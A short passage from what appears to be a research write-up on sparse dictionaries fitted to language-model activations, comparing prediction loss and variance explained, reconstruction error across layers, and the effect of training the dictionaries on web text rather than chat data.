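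Increasing the number of active latents from 80 to 160 generally reduced the prediction loss but hardly changed the variance explained, so a researcher looking only at variance would have seen little reason to use more latents. The harm to predictions from using reconstructions was low in the first two layers, rose sharply in the next three, and then gradually fell.

Wider dictionaries should continue to reduce the linear error. But if the trend that Engels and colleagues found in middle layers continues, the nonlinear error will limit how far the residual can shrink for any given number of active latents.

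The choice of text also remains a problem. He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on educational web pages, although the models are chat models. They found latents that push the models towards refusing requests, so this text did not leave out refusal entirely. But they measured the fit on other pages from the same collection. The results of Kissane and colleagues suggest that the residual would be larger in conversation.
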